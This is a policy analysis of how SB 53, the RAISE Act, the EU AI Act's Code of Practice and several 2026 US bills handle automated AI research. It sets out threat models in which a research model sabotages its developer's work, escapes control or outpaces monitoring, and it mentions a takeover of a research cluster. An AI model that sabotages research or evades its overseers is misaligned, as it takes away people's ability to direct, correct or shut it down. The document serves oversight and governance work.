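An agent that launches training runs is literally "training other models". But the phrase comes right after self-replication, which suggests that lawmakers meant a model acting on its own initiative. Engineers routinely instruct research agents to train models. The same recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which would fit an agent that used a training run for its own purposes.

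Article 3(65) contains the binding definition of systemic risk, which the Code breaks down into three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model. A research agent used only by its developer could still meet the last two conditions, because if it builds a flaw into the developer's next model, every product that runs on that model could inherit the flaw.

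Only the Code explicitly mentions automated research. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among 14 capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. The entry before it covers models that self-replicate or self-improve.

The Code attaches most of its duties to risks, and it treats automated research as a source of risk rather than a risk itself. A signatory must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and set risk tiers. It only has to consider sources as part of that work. A signatory therefore needs a tier for loss of control but not for automated research.

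The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models". A company that assessed this risk without considering its own research agents would be ignoring one of these causes.

There is a good case for treating automated research as a source of risk rather than a hazard in itself. Automating the design of an experiment does not directly hurt anyone, and a rule against the activity itself could cover ordinary coding assistants. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep AI capabilities growing at their present rate, for example if a shortage of data slowed progress.

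### Sabotage, speed and power

People have raised at least three different concerns about automated AI research. IFP discusses all three in its August report and calls them plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence.

One risk is that a model doing AI research sabotages its developer's work or escapes. IFP warns that this risk could grow if models improve faster than a company's monitoring, and might grow further if a model prone to harmful actions fully controlled the building of its successors.

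Another risk is that faster AI research outpaces safeguards, even if every model follows instructions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a marked jump in hacking ability. In the most worrying cases IFP considers, jumps of that size could come weekly or even daily. Defenders would have less time to fix software or prepare for an engineered virus.

The third concern is the power a company could gain if its internal models pull far ahead of anything the public can use. The company could take a decisive economic lead, or get an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. Kwon and Casper make the related point that companies' decisions about internal models, made without outside scrutiny, determine which public systems will exist and when.

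| Concern | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Recital 110 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research model sabotages or escapes | Yes, if one incident could be catastrophic | Yes, as an issue of control | Yes, as one of the four risks |
| Research outpaces safeguards | Only the catastrophe that might follow | Not directly | Yes, as something that makes other risks worse |
| One company gains a decisive lead | No | Possibly, as a threat to economic security or democracy | As an example to consider |

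SB 53 covers the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon, but not how quickly the model gains that ability. If a model gains it in three months instead of three years, vaccine makers have much less time to prepare.

The Code addresses this better. Its description of systemic risks includes "high velocity", meaning that a risk develops so quickly that it may outpace efforts to reduce it, and it lists the balance between offense and defense as a source of systemic risk. Companies must build a safety margin into their limits that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment. Signatories also recognize that they should consider the trajectory of research and development when they identify risks.

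Concentration of power is harder to fit into these definitions. SB 53 covers models that help criminals, commit crimes or escape control, and a model that makes its owner dominant by following its owner's instructions does none of these. The Code includes "concentration of power" among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible risks. But it isn't one of the four compulsory risks, so a company can consider it and decide that it doesn't apply, which avoids having to tell the AI Office that the company's own success is a danger to society.

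### Six months of fast research and no accident

Suppose AI leads 30% of a company's research in January and 80% by the end of June. Staff use the research model only in-house. It follows its instructions, nothing escapes, and nobody gets hurt.

IFP cites data showing that the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every seven months, so a doubling within months is already normal. If the doubling time at such a company fell to two months, the tasks would nearly triple in length over a three-month reporting period, compared with an increase of about 35% at the old pace. Over a year, they would become 64 times longer, compared with about 3.3 times at the old pace.

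| | Assess | Report | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Catastrophic risk from internal use, in the way its own framework describes | Summaries of any such assessments, normally every three months | Nothing, unless its framework promises to |
| The Act, without the Code | The model's systemic risks | Answers to any questions from the Commission | Nothing automatically, though the Commission could request safeguards after an evaluation |
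| The Code | Loss of control and other systemic risks, at trigger points it has chosen | Updates to its safety framework, and a Model Report if it releases the model | Development or use, if it judges the risk unacceptable |

The European entries assume that the Act covers the model, which is doubtful if everyone who uses it is in California. Nobody has a liability claim, and no incident report is due anywhere because there has been no incident.

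Two provisions of the Code fit this case well. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if the way it develops models "will change materially", and handing another half of the research to AI would surely be a material change. It must also take measures if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A company whose model is one doubling short of a dangerous tier would have about two months to take those measures, compared with seven at the old pace.

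Both provisions depend on the company's own judgment. A change in how it develops models requires an early reassessment only if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will make risks unacceptable. If it believes its safeguards will hold, it can wait for the regular 12-month assessment, and by then the tasks its models can complete might be 64 times longer. That assessment must cover how the company builds its models at the time and how it expects to build them over the following year.

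Voluntary policies would not clearly settle the matter. The new pace is 3.5 times the old one, which is above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but below the fivefold speedup that OpenAI treats as Critical.

### Does a duty to assess loss of control cover the rest?

Defenders of existing law can argue that it matters little whether a statute names automated research. A framework under SB 53 must already cover the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight, and that risk depends on how much of the model's work people check. Engineers may read most of the code AI writes when it leads 30% of the research, but only summaries when it leads 80%. An assessor who ignored AI's share of the research would therefore overlook a major factor in a risk the law already covers.

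The ban on misleading statements strengthens the argument, because a company that called the risk low without mentioning that people had stopped reviewing most of its research might be giving OES a materially misleading summary. The argument is stronger still in Europe, where the Code lists the level of human oversight and a model's access to tools and computing power among its sources of risk.

This is a sound reading of what a competent assessment should contain, but a company can consider how much of its research is automated without telling anyone. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to state what share of its research AI does, how much of that work people review, or how fast its models are improving. If a company that had automated 20% of its research and one that had automated 90% both told OES that loss of control remains unlikely, OES would have no way to tell them apart.

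The argument also applies to only one of the three concerns, loss of control. If a company monitors its research model closely and the model behaves as intended, faster research does not necessarily make loss of control more likely. But it still gives everyone else less time to prepare and widens the company's lead.

European rules do address automated AI research. The Model Report covers a model's role in developing other models and any plans to use AI to improve the model. It must also describe developments that change the overall risk, such as a new way of scaling up capabilities or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. The AI Office would learn a good deal from this if the company released the model. But the Code asks only for a "high-level description" of the company's plans and gives no figure for automation or speed.

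The Code could change. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended that the Commission review it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. At the pace of the company in the example, two years would be twelve doublings. The experts also called for a foresight unit in the AI Office, because it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development.

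### What would a regulator need to know?

IFP's report includes a long list of measurements that would show how far a company had automated its research. They include:

- how the company's numbers of human researchers and its use of AI for research are changing
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- how often a person reviews or intervenes in each type of task
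- how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones
- how quickly its models are improving, and why

IFP, which has examined this gap closely, wants companies to publish this information voluntarily. It opposes a legal duty to disclose these figures and would limit mandatory public disclosure to information about how companies manage the risks.

IFP would also have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write guidelines on how much risk from automated research is acceptable and how much human oversight the research needs. If a company crossed a threshold, the government and the company would consider moving researchers and computing power to safety work, defenses against misuse, or new applications of existing models. IFP does not argue that automation has already reached that point.

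A more basic difficulty is that recursive self-improvement and loss of control lack agreed evaluation methods, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework. The framework would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

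The lack of an agreed way to measure automation is a strong objection to a fixed legal limit on it, since a company could dispute every measurement, but a weaker objection to requiring disclosure. Readers could judge Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude led because the company explained its method. A law could require other companies to publish and explain similar estimates before anyone agrees on the best method.

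### Bills that name automated research

At least two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 name automated AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require evidence of it to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Its sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants to close a gap in what the government knows about AI systems capable of "accelerating their own development", according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

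The duty would apply if a model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, and the company knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. It would apply even if the company has not released the model and nobody has been harmed.

The word "unprompted" could exclude the agents in the example. They do research because staff tell them to, so their developer could argue that they have never done it unprompted. The word might instead mean that a model worked without step-by-step guidance, which would cover most research agents. Lawmakers could remove the ambiguity by deleting the word.

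A company that failed to report could owe up to $2 million for each day of the violation. In return, governments could not use what a company reported to regulate it or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use the information to respond to a danger. This protection might make companies more candid, but it would also prevent governments from regulating a company on the basis of its own report of runaway research alone.

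The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would address automated AI research more directly than the other rules. A developer that agreed to let the government test a frontier model before release would have to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model was done by AI. The disclosure could include the company's own metrics, an estimate of how much of the work went ahead without human review, and the method used to make that estimate. The test would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research by itself. The bill's sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, want to stop Washington from "essentially flying blind", according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

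Its weakness is that it works only through testing agreements, which the bill would not oblige companies to sign. The bill also contains no penalties. The agreements cover evaluations before deployment, so a company that planned to keep a research agent in-house would have little reason to submit it. If the company later released a model that the agent had helped build, the government could ask about the agent's role, but only after it had finished the work.

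The broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, does not name automated research in its definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows the one in California's SB 53. It would still improve on SB 53 in ways that matter for research models. Developers would have to review their risk assessments before any internal use, not only before extensive use. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if it injured nobody, so the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster in July would probably have qualified.

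The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model in an emergency, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. But the secretary would need to show an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill ties to the same list of weapons, crimes and loss of control. That would be hard to show if a company's research was moving very fast but had not yet gone wrong.

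The AI Kill Switch Act might give the government more room to act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. Officials would still have to find out about an internal model before they could issue such an order.
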